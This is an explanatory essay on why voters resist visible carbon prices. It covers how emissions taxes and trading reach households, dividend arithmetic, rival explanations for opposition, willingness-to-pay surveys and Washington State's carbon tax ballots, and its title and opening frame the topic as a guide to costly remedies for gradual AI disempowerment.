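# Public backlash against visible carbon costs, and what it predicts for costly remedies to AI disempowerment

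## How carbon prices reach households, and why people might resist them

A carbon price is any charge on emitting carbon dioxide (CO2), the gas from burning coal, oil and natural gas that does most to warm the climate. Governments impose one through either a carbon tax or emissions trading. A carbon tax is an amount per tonne of CO2 set by law, and tax offices usually collect it from companies that sell fuel. Under emissions trading, a government caps total emissions, issues permits (also called allowances) up to that cap, and requires emitters to hand one in for every tonne. The permits have a market price, which emitters pass on to their customers. Economists have recommended both methods for decades and both have spread, but prices that people can see on a fuel bill have been defeated in referendums, met with mass protests and repealed. That record may matter outside climate policy, since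 remedies for other slow, shared harms could also require people to give something up now. One such harm is AI disempowerment, people's gradual loss of influence over the economy, politics and culture as AI systems replace human participation. Some measures against it would leave individuals with less money, convenience or access.

According to the World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026), governments had 87 carbon pricing policies in force by May 2026, covering just over 29 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions at an average price of nearly 21 dollars a tonne. These policies raised more than 107 billion dollars in 2025, up from less than 30 billion in 2016. The growth has come mainly from emissions trading. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that trading revenue rose by 13 per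 cent in 2025 to more than 80 billion dollars, while carbon tax revenue fell by 20 per cent to 27 billion, largely because Canada scrapped its federal charge on fuel.

### Why economists favour a price

The economic case for a carbon price is that it cuts emissions at a lower total cost than a uniform rule when some firms can cut more cheaply than others. Suppose one firm can avoid CO2 for 20 euros a tonne and another for 80, and a regulator wants emissions to fall by two tonnes. A rule that makes each firm cut one tonne costs them 100 euros in all. Under a price of 50 euros a tonne, the first firm cuts both tonnes for 40 euros, because that costs it less than paying the charge, and the second firm pays. Emissions fall by the same two tonnes for less than half the cost, and the regulator doesn't need to know either firm's options. *Overcoming public resistance to carbon taxes* (Carattini,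 Carvalho and Fankhauser, 2018), a review of research on public attitudes, stresses this last advantage and two others: a tax prescribes no technology, and it raises public revenue, whereas a subsidy spends it.

*EU ETS2 and Social Climate Fund* (Vella, Mayeres and colleagues, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that avoiding a tonne of CO2 costs around 400 euros on average in transport and 210 euros in buildings. A single carbon price across both should therefore cut emissions proportionally more in buildings than in transport.

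A carbon tax fixes the price of emissions but leaves their quantity uncertain. A cap limits the quantity, so the permit price rises if people find it hard to give up fossil fuels. Households can know a tax rate in advance, although the government may not keep to its schedule. Carattini and colleagues report that Britain introduced a carbon tax on power generation in 2013 at 16 pounds a tonne and planned to raise it to 30 pounds by 2020, but froze it at about 18 pounds from 2015.

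Emissions trading used to be for large factories and power stations, because it was impractical for millions of drivers to bid for permits. The European Union's planned system for road transport and heating fuels, ETS2, avoids this problem by charging the fuel suppliers. From 2028 they will buy allowances at auction and surrender them to cover the fuel they sell, while households will not deal with the system, according to the European Commission's *About the ETS2*. The cap should bring emissions 42 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030. If the allowance price passes 45 euros (in 2020 money) during the first two years, a reserve can release extra allowances to hold it down.

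### From a tonne of CO2 to a litre of petrol

Burning a US gallon of petrol releases 8,887 grams of CO2, or about 2.3 kilograms a litre, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Greenhouse Gas Emissions from a Typical Passenger Vehicle*. A carbon price of 50 euros a tonne, or 5 cents a kilogram, therefore adds roughly 11.5 cents to a litre of petrol, or about 14 cents with value-added tax at 20 per cent. Diesel emits nearly 2.7 kilograms a litre, so its price rises by about 13.5 cents before that tax. The agency estimates that a typical American car emits 4.6 tonnes a year, which would cost its owner 230 euros at this carbon price.

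Fifty euros a tonne is a realistic carbon price for Europe. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the French carbon tax on road fuels is 44.6 euros a tonne and the German price corridor for 2026 is 55 to 65 euros. The forecasts it collected for the first year of ETS2 range from under 40 euros to 63. Euronews (2024) estimated that a 45-euro price would add about 10 cents a litre, but warned that the carbon price could rise well above 45 euros if home insulation and electric cars spread too slowly to keep up with the shrinking cap. Fuel costs also depend on the oil market, and by June 2026 Europeans were already facing high costs because of the US-led war against Iran and the bloc's dependence on imported fuel (Euronews, 2026).

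The supplier pays the government but does not necessarily bear the cost. Economists use the word incidence for who bears a tax, and how much of it, after prices adjust. Buyers tend to bear most of a tax on fuel, because most drivers have no quick substitute for driving. Vella and colleagues report that a 10 per cent rise in the fuel price cuts consumption by 1.5 to 3 per cent within a year and by 3 to 8 per cent over five to ten years. An extra 14 cents on petrol at 1.70 euros a litre is a rise of about 8 per cent. It would cut driving and fuel use by about 1 to 2.5 per cent in the first year, which few people would notice on the road.

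### Who pays and who gains

How a government uses the revenue from a carbon price can matter more to a household than the price itself. One option is a dividend, also called a rebate, which pays every adult or household the same amount. In an example with three households and invented incomes, a tax of 50 euros a tonne raises 525 euros, which the government splits equally among them.

| Emissions | Income | Tax paid | Dividend | Net result | Tax as share of income | Net result as share of income |
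|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tonnes | €15,000 | €100 | €175 | +€75 | 0.67% | +0.50% |
| 2.5 tonnes | €30,000 | €125 | €175 | +€50 | 0.42% | +0.17% |
| 6 tonnes | €90,000 | €300 | €175 | −€125 | 0.33% | −0.14% |

A household's net result is the tax rate multiplied by the gap between average emissions and its own. One heavy emitter raises the average here to 3.5 tonnes, which is more than the middle household emits, so two of the three households gain and the third loses as much as the other two gain combined. Households still have an incentive to cut emissions, because in a country of millions, a household that avoids a tonne saves 50 euros in tax and reduces its own dividend by far less than a cent.

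Without the dividend, the same tax takes twice as large a share of income from the poorest household as from the richest. Economists call such a tax regressive, and one that takes a larger share from the rich progressive. Carbon taxes are often regressive because, as the economists Douenne and Fabre explain, poorer households spend fewer euros on polluting goods but a larger share of their income. For France, they estimate that a 50-euro tax with a dividend of 110 euros a year per adult would leave 70 per cent of households better off.

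How regressive a carbon tax appears depends on the country and the economist's model. In *Modelling Distributional Impacts of Carbon Taxation*, Linden, O'Donoghue and Sologon (2026) pooled 217 estimates from 75 papers on 71 countries. Much of this literature finds regressive results more often in richer countries, because the share of spending on energy first rises with income and then falls, although one earlier review disputed the pattern. Regressive results are less likely when the model also taxes emissions embodied in imported goods, and more likely when it includes knock-on effects on wages and profits. Studies of the same country can contradict each other, but among the conflicting results that Linden and colleagues list, regressive findings outnumber the rest for France, Spain, Britain and the United States.

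Averages by income also hide a politically important group. The six-tonne household in the table is rich, but a poor family with an old oil boiler and a long drive to work could emit as much. Vella and colleagues list who is exposed in this way: people in regions with little public transport, people in badly insulated homes, and tenants, whose landlords would have to pay for insulation while the tenants saved on the bills. An equal dividend can be progressive overall and still leave many such households paying more than they get back.

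Governments can use carbon revenue in other ways, and experts and the public tend to rank these differently. Fiscal experts usually prefer to put the revenue into the general budget, and many economists prefer to cut taxes on work or profits. Carattini and colleagues found that focus groups in Denmark, France, Germany, Ireland and the United Kingdom most often preferred to spend it on further emission cuts, followed by help for vulnerable people, with cuts in other taxes last. ETS2 follows the public's ranking fairly closely, since member states must spend the revenue on climate action and social measures.

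Economists' advice on carbon pricing has changed. In 1997, according to the think tank Bruegel, some 2,500 economists signed a statement recommending either carbon taxes or auctioned permits, with the revenue used to reduce the deficit or other taxes. The 2019 *Economists' Statement on Carbon Dividends*, whose signatories included 28 Nobel laureates, recommended only a carbon tax, which it called "the most cost-effective lever". It proposed returning all the revenue to citizens in equal rebates, partly to make the tax politically viable. Stand-Up Economist's *Why I'm not signing the economists' statement on carbon dividends* supports carbon taxes and objects almost solely to the clause about returning all the revenue equally.

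### The puzzle

Majorities in most countries want action on climate change, and economists have seldom agreed so widely on a policy as they do on carbon taxes, yet few countries have one. Carattini and colleagues counted 18 countries and two Canadian provinces with a carbon tax in 2016, compared with 176 countries that had targets for renewable energy or energy efficiency. Swiss voters rejected energy taxes in 2000 and 2015, Washington State voters rejected a carbon tax in 2016, and Australia repealed its carbon price in 2014. Even small costs have provoked opposition. In 1993 President Clinton retreated from an energy tax that would have added at most 7.5 cents to a gallon of petrol, after a rebellion in his own party, according to a December 2018 article on the website of Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy. In the same article the Harvard economist N. Gregory Mankiw, who advocates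 carbon taxes, said that economists were convinced of their virtue but "the median citizen is not". Most citizens would gain financially if the revenue were returned as a dividend, so the resistance can't be explained simply by a wish to avoid paying.

### Rival explanations and what would test them

The middle household in the table emits 2.5 tonnes and ends up with 50 euros more. If it considered only its own finances and believed the calculation, it would vote for the policy. There are at least six explanations for why it might vote against it. Several could be true at once, but they imply different ways of changing the household's mind.

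**Free riding.** People may refuse to pay for a benefit that everyone shares. The economist Mancur Olson first published this theory in 1965 and summarises it in an encyclopaedia entry, *collective action* (2008). He reasons that when nobody can be excluded from a benefit, people get it whether or not they help to provide it. In a group of a million, each member receives a millionth of what their own effort achieves, so a self-interested member does nothing. A stable climate is a benefit of this kind. Yet the theory fits a vote on a carbon tax less well than it seems to. Olson regards taxes as the remedy for free riding in large groups because they make everybody contribute, and a voter in a referendum is deciding for the whole country. The middle household is not even making a sacrifice. Free riding can explain that household's no vote only if it happens between countries, with voters unwilling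 to act while foreigners go on emitting.

If that is what moves people, support should rise when other large emitters adopt similar prices, and equally costly climate measures should meet about the same resistance whatever their form. It would count against this explanation if people didn't care what other countries do, or if they rejected measures they knew they would gain from. Political scientists disagree about whether governments behave this way. Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argued in 2020 that fights within countries over who wins and who loses explain climate politics better than free-riding does. Kennard and Schnakenberg objected to their test of the theory in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action* (2023), and Aklin and Mildenberger defended their view in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* (2023).

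**Loss aversion.** *Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) proposed that people generally feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) added that the difference is far too large for income effects to explain. Suppose a euro lost weighs twice as much as a euro gained. If the middle household subtracts its tax from its dividend, it sees a gain of 50 euros. If it considers the two separately, the 125 euros it pays weigh as 250 against a dividend of 175, and it feels 75 euros worse off. Even the two-tonne household, which gains the most in the table, would feel 25 euros worse off.

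If loss aversion explains the resistance, a dividend shown on the fuel bill should win more support than a cheque that arrives months later, and losers should fight harder than winners. Repealing a dividend should also meet resistance, because people who have come to count on it would experience its removal as a loss. If people see the carbon cost and the dividend side by side and still refuse, or if a government abolishes a dividend and few recipients object, loss aversion is probably not the main cause. It is also not the cause when people have misjudged their net gain or loss, as many French respondents to Douenne and Fabre's survey had, because a household that expects to lose money has reason to vote no without giving losses extra weight. The theory also describes choices among gambles, and may not carry over fully to a referendum on fuel tax.

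**Traceable costs.** Political scientists have paid more attention to the politicians who must answer for a cost. R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that voters punish a legislator for a cost when they notice it, can connect it to a government decision, and can see the legislator's part in that decision. R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about escaping blame than earning credit, because voters respond more strongly to losses than to gains. Here, a visible cost is one that people notice and can trace to a particular policy. A fuel tax is highly visible because it takes effect on a known date, people know which minister introduced it, and petrol stations post their prices by the road. A fuel-efficiency standard might add as much to a household's yearly spending by raising the price of a new car, but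 hardly anyone would know. Carattini and colleagues note that people also tend to overlook what subsidies cost them in higher income taxes or electricity bills.

The clearest evidence that visibility drives opposition would be two policies that cost people the same, with the more visible one drawing more opposition. Studies of tax visibility attempt something close to this comparison. It would also support the idea if governments replaced taxes with standards or upstream permits when protests started. The 2025 revenue figures look like such a swap, with trading up and taxes down, but trading has mostly charged power stations and industry, so the figures can't separate the effect of visibility from the effect of who pays. The idea would be weaker if people were just as hostile to a cost they couldn't pick out of the price.

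**Unfairness and futility.** The middle household might turn down its 50 euros because it thinks the tax punishes a poorer neighbour or does nothing for the climate. Carattini and colleagues found that both objections recur across countries, along with fears about jobs and household budgets. Both objections are partly right. A carbon tax without a dividend is often regressive, and a driver who says that an extra 14 cents will not change how people get to work is nearly right about the first year but less so about the next ten. Carattini and colleagues also cite evidence that carbon prices reduce emissions.

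If such beliefs decide votes, support should grow when the poor get more of the money, when people see proof of lower emissions, and when they have lived with the policy for a while. Something similar happened in Stockholm, where many opponents of a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the city, came to support it after a trial reduced traffic. But people can't see avoided CO2 the way they can see lighter traffic, and Carattini and colleagues warn against assuming that the lesson carries over. The contrary evidence would be people who accept the corrected facts and still oppose the policy, or who accept only the facts that suit a view they already hold, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. People reasoning this way would call the policy "unfair" and "useless" to justify opposition that has other causes. Douenne and Fabre found that beliefs and opposition influenced each other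 in France.

Households may understand the arithmetic of a carbon dividend but distrust the government to pay it, or expect the next budget to eliminate it. In the article from Columbia's Center on Global Energy Policy, Mankiw forecast that a tax with a dividend should be popular if people believe the government will carry out the plan as written. People who think the tax cannot reduce emissions may also suspect that the government is after the money. Carattini and colleagues concede that governments probably would welcome the revenue, and France planned in 2018 to use it to reduce the deficit.

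If distrust is the main cause of opposition, opposition should be strongest where people trust government least and where the revenue goes into the general budget. It should weaken when a law commits the revenue to a stated use, or when people receive their first payment before they face the first charge. If dividends arrived on time for years and support didn't rise, it would be hard to explain the opposition mainly by distrust, unless people hadn't noticed the payments.

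**Organised opposition.** The explanations so far would hold even if nobody campaigned against the tax. But Olson's theory also implies that small groups with a lot at stake organise easily, while consumers and taxpayers, who are many and each have little at stake, do not. A few fuel companies facing large losses will pay for advertisements, but millions of households that each stand to gain 50 euros will not organise to defend the tax. Carattini and colleagues give Australia as the prominent example, where industry lobbying first delayed a carbon price and then helped to undo it. Political parties have their own motives, since a new fuel charge is easy to campaign against, whatever their members think about the climate.

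If this is the main cause, a household's vote depends mostly on which party it follows and which advertisements reach it, and only a little on its fuel bill. Support should start high and drop once a real proposal comes under attack before a vote (the campaign effect). The drop should be steepest among followers of the party that leads the attack, and a tax that all the main parties back should survive. Defeats in which supporters outspent opponents would be evidence against this explanation, as would protests that began before any party or industry had taken up the cause. The campaign effect is hard to interpret, however, because campaigns inform people as well as mislead them. When support falls in the last weeks before a vote, some voters may have believed a false advertisement, and others may have just found out what the tax would cost.

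## What surveys say about concern and willingness to pay

Opinion surveys are usually the only evidence of how much support existed before a campaign reduced it. They measure stated support, which is approval that has no consequences for the respondent. Large majorities approve of action on climate change when no cost is mentioned. Those majorities shrink as pollsters move from concern to policy in general, then to a particular policy, and finally to a specific monthly cost. Even a cost of one dollar a month eliminates a good deal of the support.

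### One per cent of income

In 2021 and 2022, interviewers for the Gallup World Poll asked 129,902 people in 125 countries about global warming, by telephone or face to face. Eighty-nine per cent said their national government should do more to fight it, and 86 per cent said the people of their country should try to fight it. Sixty-nine per cent said they would contribute 1 per cent of their household income every month to that end, another 6 per cent would give a smaller share, and about a quarter would give nothing.

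In 114 of the 125 countries, more than half of respondents said they would give 1 per cent of their household income to fight global warming, though the share ranged from 30 to 93 per cent across countries. It averaged 78 per cent in the poorest fifth of countries and 62 per cent in the richest fifth, which includes most of the countries whose governments have lost fights over carbon prices.

This wording makes it easy to say yes, because it names no policy or tax collector and "contribute" could mean a donation that people are free to stop. A share of income is also harder to picture than a sum on a bill. For a household earning 90,000 dollars a year, 1 per cent is 75 dollars a month. When American pollsters gave that sum as the cost of a new law in 2025, 18 per cent of respondents supported the law.

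### A price per month

That result comes from a series of surveys on willingness to pay (the most a person would give up to have a policy), which the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC) and the Energy Policy Institute at the University of Chicago (EPIC) have run since 2016. In September 2025, AP-NORC (2025) asked 3,154 American adults about everything from their belief in climate change to their willingness to pay, so the narrowing appears within a single sample. Seventy-three per cent said climate change was happening, 60 per cent wanted the United States to take a more active role in global efforts against it, and 56 per cent supported a tax on companies' carbon emissions.

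AP-NORC then asked respondents to suppose Congress was going to impose a carbon fee that would raise their household's monthly costs for electricity, heating and motor fuel. Each respondent saw one of six amounts, chosen at random, and could support the fee, oppose it or do neither.

| Added cost per month | Support 2021 | Support 2023 | Support 2024 | Support 2025 | Opposition 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
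| $1 | 52% | 38% | 45% | 38% | 40% |
| $10 | 35% | 31% | 37% | 30% | 42% |
| $20 | 37% | 29% | 34% | 29% | 42% |
| $40 | 32% | 27% | 29% | 24% | 48% |
| $75 | 27% | 22% | 25% | 18% | 53% |
| $100 | 31% | 21% | 25% | 22% | 47% |

In 2025, support was 18 points lower for a $1 fee on households than for a tax on companies. Raising the fee from $1 to $100 lowered support by only another 16 points. Companies would pass much of their tax on to customers, and at any substantial rate it would cost a household far more than $1. The questions about the fee and the tax also differ in other ways, but respondents seem to have reacted more to who is charged than to the amount.

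Strong opposition depended even less on the amount. Twenty-seven per cent strongly opposed the fee at one dollar a month, and 34 per cent did at 100 dollars. Hardly anyone can be worried about affording a dollar a month, so most of the strong opposition must have another source. Loss aversion doesn't explain it well either, because a one-dollar loss is still very small when its weight is doubled. These people may have expected the fee to rise, distrusted Congress with the money, thought the law useless or disliked any new tax, but these motives can't be separated using the survey.

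Respondents also heard nothing about how the revenue would be used. The fee was presented only as a cost, so the series reveals little about how households that would gain from a dividend would react. It does show how people react to the part of a carbon price they see first. At 50 euros a tonne, petrol for a typical American car would cost about 19 euros more a month, so that increase alone is close to the 20-dollar row of the table.

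The same data look more favorable when reported as an average. EPIC (2025) put average willingness to pay at about 30 dollars a month. EPIC's *Public Opinion on Energy & Climate* (2026) gives about 29 dollars for the July 2026 wave, the lowest in a decade after adjusting for inflation, but also reports that most Americans are unwilling to pay a monthly fee. The average can still be this high because a minority would pay a lot. Adding up the 2025 support at each step of the table gives a mean of roughly 24 dollars, even if nobody would pay more than 100. The median is below one dollar, since fewer than half of respondents supported even that. A cost-benefit study would use the mean, but the median is more relevant to a referendum because the outcome depends on the median voter.

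Willingness to pay has fallen since 2021, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. EPIC and AP-NORC (2025) stressed that support for paying one dollar fell from 52 to 38 per cent. Only 228 people were asked about one dollar in 2021, so the 52 per cent figure could easily be six points too high or too low. Support was already at 38 per cent in 2023, then rose and fell again, and at most amounts the 2025 results are within a few points of those for 2023. Comparisons with earlier waves are less reliable, because AP-NORC used to ask about a fee on the electricity bill alone. The Washington Times (2019) reported that in the 2018 poll, 57 per cent would have voted for a one-dollar fee of that kind and 28 per cent for a ten-dollar fee.

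Napolitan News Service (2026) got a similar result in an April 2026 online survey of 1,000 registered voters, in which 69 per cent were unwilling to pay ten dollars a month to combat climate change.

### Taxes, standards, subsidies and bans

In *Understanding Support for Inefficient Environmental Policy Instruments*, Jiang, Lauletta and colleagues (2026) described four policies to respondents: a tax on electricity consumers, a tax on power plants, a tradable permit system, and a standard limiting each plant's emissions rate. They told respondents that each policy would cut greenhouse gas emissions from American power plants by 20 per cent, so that no one would prefer the alternatives to taxes because they thought those cut more pollution. They surveyed 1,817 adults from a randomly recruited panel in spring 2023, and half answered before seeing any explanatory video.

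In that half, 14 per cent supported the consumer tax and 27 per cent supported the tax on power plants. The standard did best, but fewer than 40 per cent supported it and about as many opposed it. When respondents had to rank the four policies, about half put the standard first and only 6 per cent put the consumer tax first. When they chose how strict each policy should be, they wanted a standard to cut emissions by 13 per cent on average, but a consumer tax to cut them by only 1 or 2 per cent. A government that insists on the economists' preferred method may therefore have to settle for a much weaker target.

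Support for the tax on power plants was half of what AP-NORC found for a carbon tax on companies. Jiang and colleagues asked about a specific cut in a specific industry, which may explain some of the difference. Before asking whether respondents supported each policy, they also told them that the average household's electricity bill was $112 a month and asked them to estimate how the policy would change it. Thinking about the bill may have turned some people against the tax.

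Respondents expected the consumer tax to raise bills most, and the tax on power plants to raise them more than the standard would. Environmental economists who answered the same questions believed that standards raise bills more than taxes or permits do. Textbook theory supports the economists on consumer and producer taxes, since who sends the money to the government has little effect on who bears the tax. The public's view of standards is easier to defend. In the earlier example of two firms, cutting emissions cost 100 euros under the uniform rule and only 40 euros under the 50-euro price. But if each firm emitted two tonnes to begin with, the second would also pay 100 euros in tax, so their customers might have to cover 140 euros. The price still costs society less, because 100 of those euros are now public money, but customers benefit only if the government gives it back. Jiang and colleagues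 acknowledge that people who count the tax itself could reasonably expect it to raise bills more than a standard would, provided the standard doesn't waste too much.

Taxes on consumers have long been unpopular. The Center for Global Development's *The People Fear Climate Change but Economists Don't Understand People?* (2010) quotes a poll in which 78 per cent of Americans opposed taxes on electricity to reduce consumption and 72 per cent opposed taxes on petrol, while 84 per cent favoured tax breaks for utilities that made more clean power. Taxpayers would also have paid for the tax breaks, but less visibly. The Program for Public Consultation's *In Battleground States and Districts, People Agree on What To Do* (September 2026) reported that majorities of both parties in all 11 states and 28 congressional districts surveyed supported tax incentives for clean energy, stricter fuel-economy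 rules for new cars and a minimum share of clean electricity.

Subsidies aren't always more popular than taxes, though. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 41 per cent supported incentives for buying electric cars, 15 points fewer than supported the carbon tax on companies. Drivers who can't afford a new car may see the incentive as a gift to richer people.

Support for bans varies even more. Jiang and colleagues cite a 20-country survey in which bans on polluting cars were more popular than taxes on flying or fossil fuels. But most of Napolitan's respondents opposed a ban on gas stoves and limits on non-essential flights, while strongly supporting lower highway speed limits and more remote work. A ban on something people already use is as visible a loss as a tax. A rule about which cars manufacturers may sell in future intrudes less on people until they need a new car.

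### Which beliefs go with support

*Fighting Climate Change* (Dechezleprêtre, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of why people favour or oppose particular climate policies. It surveyed 40,000 people in 20 countries, which together produce 72 per cent of the world's CO2 emissions according to the study's 2022 working paper. Three beliefs mattered most for support: whether the policy would reduce emissions, how it would affect low-income households, and whether the respondent's own household would gain or lose.

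They also showed some respondents educational videos, which raised support when they explained how the policies work but not when they only described the effects of climate change. This makes sense if most opponents already worry about the climate but doubt the remedy. That is also the most likely explanation for a survey in which 73 per cent believe in climate change and 38 per cent would accept a one-dollar fee.

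Bergquist, Nilsson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in a 2022 meta-analysis that combined 89 datasets from 33 countries. They compared 15 possible influences on support for climate taxes and laws. Perceived fairness was the best predictor of support, followed by perceived effectiveness, while knowledge about climate change predicted support only weakly.

When Jiang and colleagues asked respondents what had influenced their ranking of the four policies, 69.8 per cent chose electricity bills, ahead of fairness at 54.9 per cent and inequality at 39.6 per cent. The results are less contradictory than they look, because respondents had just estimated the effect on bills, which would have made them think about bills, and all four policies cut emissions equally, so respondents had no reason to prefer one for its effectiveness. Fairness and cost also overlap, since people who expect a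 large rise in bills will often think it unfair to the poor.

These correlations don't show that the beliefs shape support for the tax, because motivated reasoning would produce the same pattern. The videos are better evidence because viewers were randomly assigned, so the difference in support must come from the videos. But explaining how a carbon tax works can change several beliefs at once, and viewers who trust experts may simply take their word for it.

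### Has concern fallen, or only its priority?

American belief in climate change has barely changed. The share who told AP-NORC that it was happening was 77 per cent in 2016 and 73 per cent in 2025, and never fell below 71 per cent between those years. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that belief remained stable in the July 2026 wave of 3,424 adults. In February, YouGov (2026) found that 59 per cent thought human activity was changing the climate, and that majorities wanted the country to do more about it. By May, more than half still told the Pew Research Center that climate change was a very or moderately big problem, even though high prices, war in the Middle East and AI had drawn attention away from it in the election year (Insurance Journal, *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change*, 2026).

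People give climate change a lower priority than household costs. In AP-NORC's 2025 survey, 47 per cent called climate policy very or extremely important to them personally, against 78 per cent for the economy and 80 per cent for health care. In an April 2026 Napolitan News Service survey, 59 per cent of voters said cheaper and more reliable energy for families mattered more than lower emissions. In October 2026, Searchlight Institute's *When it Comes to Energy Policy, Voters are Most Worried About Costs* (2026) described the cost of living as the dominant issue of the midterm elections, although 55 per cent of voters thought fighting climate change was compatible with lowering energy costs.

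It is less clear whether the priority has fallen. The share calling energy policy very or extremely important dropped from 58 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, while the share for the economy fell only two points. But the share for foreign policy fell ten points between 2023 and 2025, so people may have become less inclined to call anything important. Napolitan recorded a change in the other direction, with the share of voters who put low car prices ahead of cutting emissions falling from 60 per cent in April 2022 to 50 per cent in March 2025.

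American voters still care about the climate, but they have also come to expect somebody else to pay for addressing it. In 2019, half of Americans told AP-NORC that individuals had a great deal or a lot of responsibility for addressing climate change. That share fell to 31 per cent in 2025, then rose to about four in ten in 2026. The share assigning that much responsibility to the federal government fell only from 64 to 60 per cent between 2019 and 2025. EPIC's 2026 survey fits this pattern. Willingness to pay reached its lowest level, while 62 per cent said companies should pay a carbon tax, six points more than had supported one the year before.

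### What a costless answer is worth

Survey respondents who agree to pay ten dollars a month don't actually have to pay it. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias, and it usually makes people look more generous than they are. In a test of the Gallup question, nearly 2,000 Americans could divide a sum of money between themselves and a climate charity. Those who had said they would contribute 1 per cent of their income gave the charity 43 per cent more than the others did, so the answers do help predict behaviour. But giving away money a researcher has just provided is easier than paying a new charge every month, and the test doesn't show whether 69 per cent of people would really pay.

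Some respondents also want to look good, particularly to an interviewer on their doorstep. Jiang and colleagues checked for one form of this in a separate online survey by warning some people that researchers would scrutinise their answers. The warning made people feel more closely watched but did not change how much the videos affected them. This suggests that the videos' effect did not come from a wish to impress researchers, but respondents could still have exaggerated their answers whether or not they saw the videos.

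Survey results also depend on who is sampled. Jiang and colleagues gave the same survey to volunteers on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Seventy-seven per cent of the volunteers believed that humans cause climate change, compared with 61 per cent of the randomly recruited panel. The two groups also differed on policy, and age, income and education could not fully explain the differences. The answers of volunteers who spend hours a week on research surveys are a poor guide to how the public would vote in a referendum.

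Even honest answers from a good sample may not last. Mother Jones' *Support for climate change policies is a mile wide* (2019) describes an experiment in which 70 per cent of respondents backed a carbon tax. Support fell to 53 per cent after researchers told them about a plan to enrol households in renewable electricity by default. The samples were moderate in size, but a second round gave the same result. Nobody had argued against the tax; respondents had only learned of an alternative that sounded less painful, which opponents of a real carbon tax can nearly always offer. Washington State has held three votes on carbon pricing since 2016, and voters heard from such opponents before each one.

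## Washington State: two defeats and a repeal that failed

Few American states looked as ready for a carbon price as Washington. Marinescu, Anderson and Shor (2019), in *It's Ideology, Stupid*, rank it tenth among the states in support for Hillary Clinton in 2016. Karceski (2022), in *Efforts to tax carbon in Washington State*, notes that demand for climate action there is fairly high, local fossil fuel interests are weak, and the state already relies unusually heavily on indirect taxes. Its voters still rejected a carbon tax in 2016 and again in 2018. In 2024 they voted on whether to repeal a carbon price that the legislature had passed without a public vote, and about 62 per cent chose to keep it.

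### Two ways to spend the money

The first two proposals were initiatives, laws that citizens write and put to a statewide vote by collecting signatures. Carbon Washington, a small grassroots group led by the economist Yoram Bauman, gathered more than 350,000 signatures for Initiative 732 (I-732). Bauman hoped to win over moderates and conservatives, so the plan was revenue-neutral, with cuts in other taxes offsetting what the carbon tax raised. Initiative 1631 (I-1631) came two years later from the Alliance for Jobs and Clean Energy, a coalition of environmental, labour and social justice groups. It would have spent the revenue on green projects, and its ballot text called the charge a fee. The comparison below uses figures from *Can Pigou at the Polls Stop Us Melting the Poles?* (Anderson, Marinescu and Shor, 2019), the most detailed study of the two votes.

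| | I-732 (2016) | I-1631 (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per tonne of CO2 | $15, rising to $25 after six months, then by 3.5% a year up to $100 | $15 from 2020, rising by $2 a year until the state met its emission targets |
| Use of revenue | Sales tax cut from 6.5% to 5.5%; a 25% top-up of the federal tax credit for low earners; a business tax on manufacturers cut almost to zero | 70% for clean air and energy, 25% for water and forests, 5% for communities |
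| Spending in support | $3.2 million | $16.4 million |
| Spending in opposition | $1.4 million | $31.6 million |
| Yes vote | 40.75% | 43.44% |

Most members of the Alliance opposed I-732 or, like the Sierra Club, declined to support it. They feared it would leave the state short of money for other programmes. The state's budget office expected revenue to fall by 0.95 per cent, while Carbon Washington expected it to rise by 1.1 to 1.6 per cent. The Alliance also wanted the revenue for green jobs and poorer communities, believed that such spending polled better, and felt that Bauman's group had drafted the measure without consulting it. The two sides discussed a compromise before the vote but could not agree on one.

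Supporters of I-732 outspent opponents by more than two to one and still lost by 18 points, so a carbon tax can lose without heavy industry spending against it. In 2018, three oil companies, BP America, Phillips 66 and Andeavor, gave about $26 million of the $32 million spent against I-1631, which still did slightly better than I-732.

### Ideology and cost

Anderson and colleagues compared the results of both votes in 6,038 precincts, the small areas for which Washington reports its results. They built an index of each precinct's ideology from its votes on twelve other ballot measures in the same two elections, on subjects such as gun control, the minimum wage and campaign finance. The index accounts for 91 per cent of the variation in carbon tax votes between precincts. Support falls by 81 points from the most liberal precinct to the most conservative. The Republican share of the presidential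 vote accounts for slightly less of the variation, 87 per cent, and adding it to the index hardly improves the prediction.

Two of the twelve measures concerned a clean-car subsidy and a tax on oil, so the index partly overlaps with environmental policy. But precincts that favoured gun control and a higher minimum wage were also more likely to back the carbon tax, even after the researchers controlled for party, income, education and many other factors. More importantly, the 91 per cent figure applies to precincts, not individual voters. In the researchers' 2018 national survey, ideology explained only 28 per cent of the variation between individuals. A precinct's result is far easier to predict than a resident's vote because most personal reasons for voting either way cancel out across hundreds of votes.

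How the revenue would be used also mattered, mostly to liberals. In the most liberal tenth of the electorate, I-1631 did 12.5 points better than I-732. Its gains across the six most liberal tenths added 3.35 points to the statewide result, and its losses in the other four took away 0.66. The Alliance was right that green spending would attract liberals, but it attracted too few. Even if all six liberal tenths had swung as far as the most liberal one, I-1631 would have reached only 47.6 per cent. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of revenue use, because 2018 was a midterm election and opponents spent 22 times as much as they had in 2016.

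Anderson and colleagues estimated what the taxes would have cost people by adding up the extra fuel costs for each precinct's car commuters and the extra energy costs for its homes, which they based on the number of rooms. At about 50 dollars a tonne, the average rate they derived from the two schedules, the taxes would have cost each person 266 dollars a year. A voter who thought only about the initial rate of 15 dollars a tonne would have expected to pay about 80 dollars.

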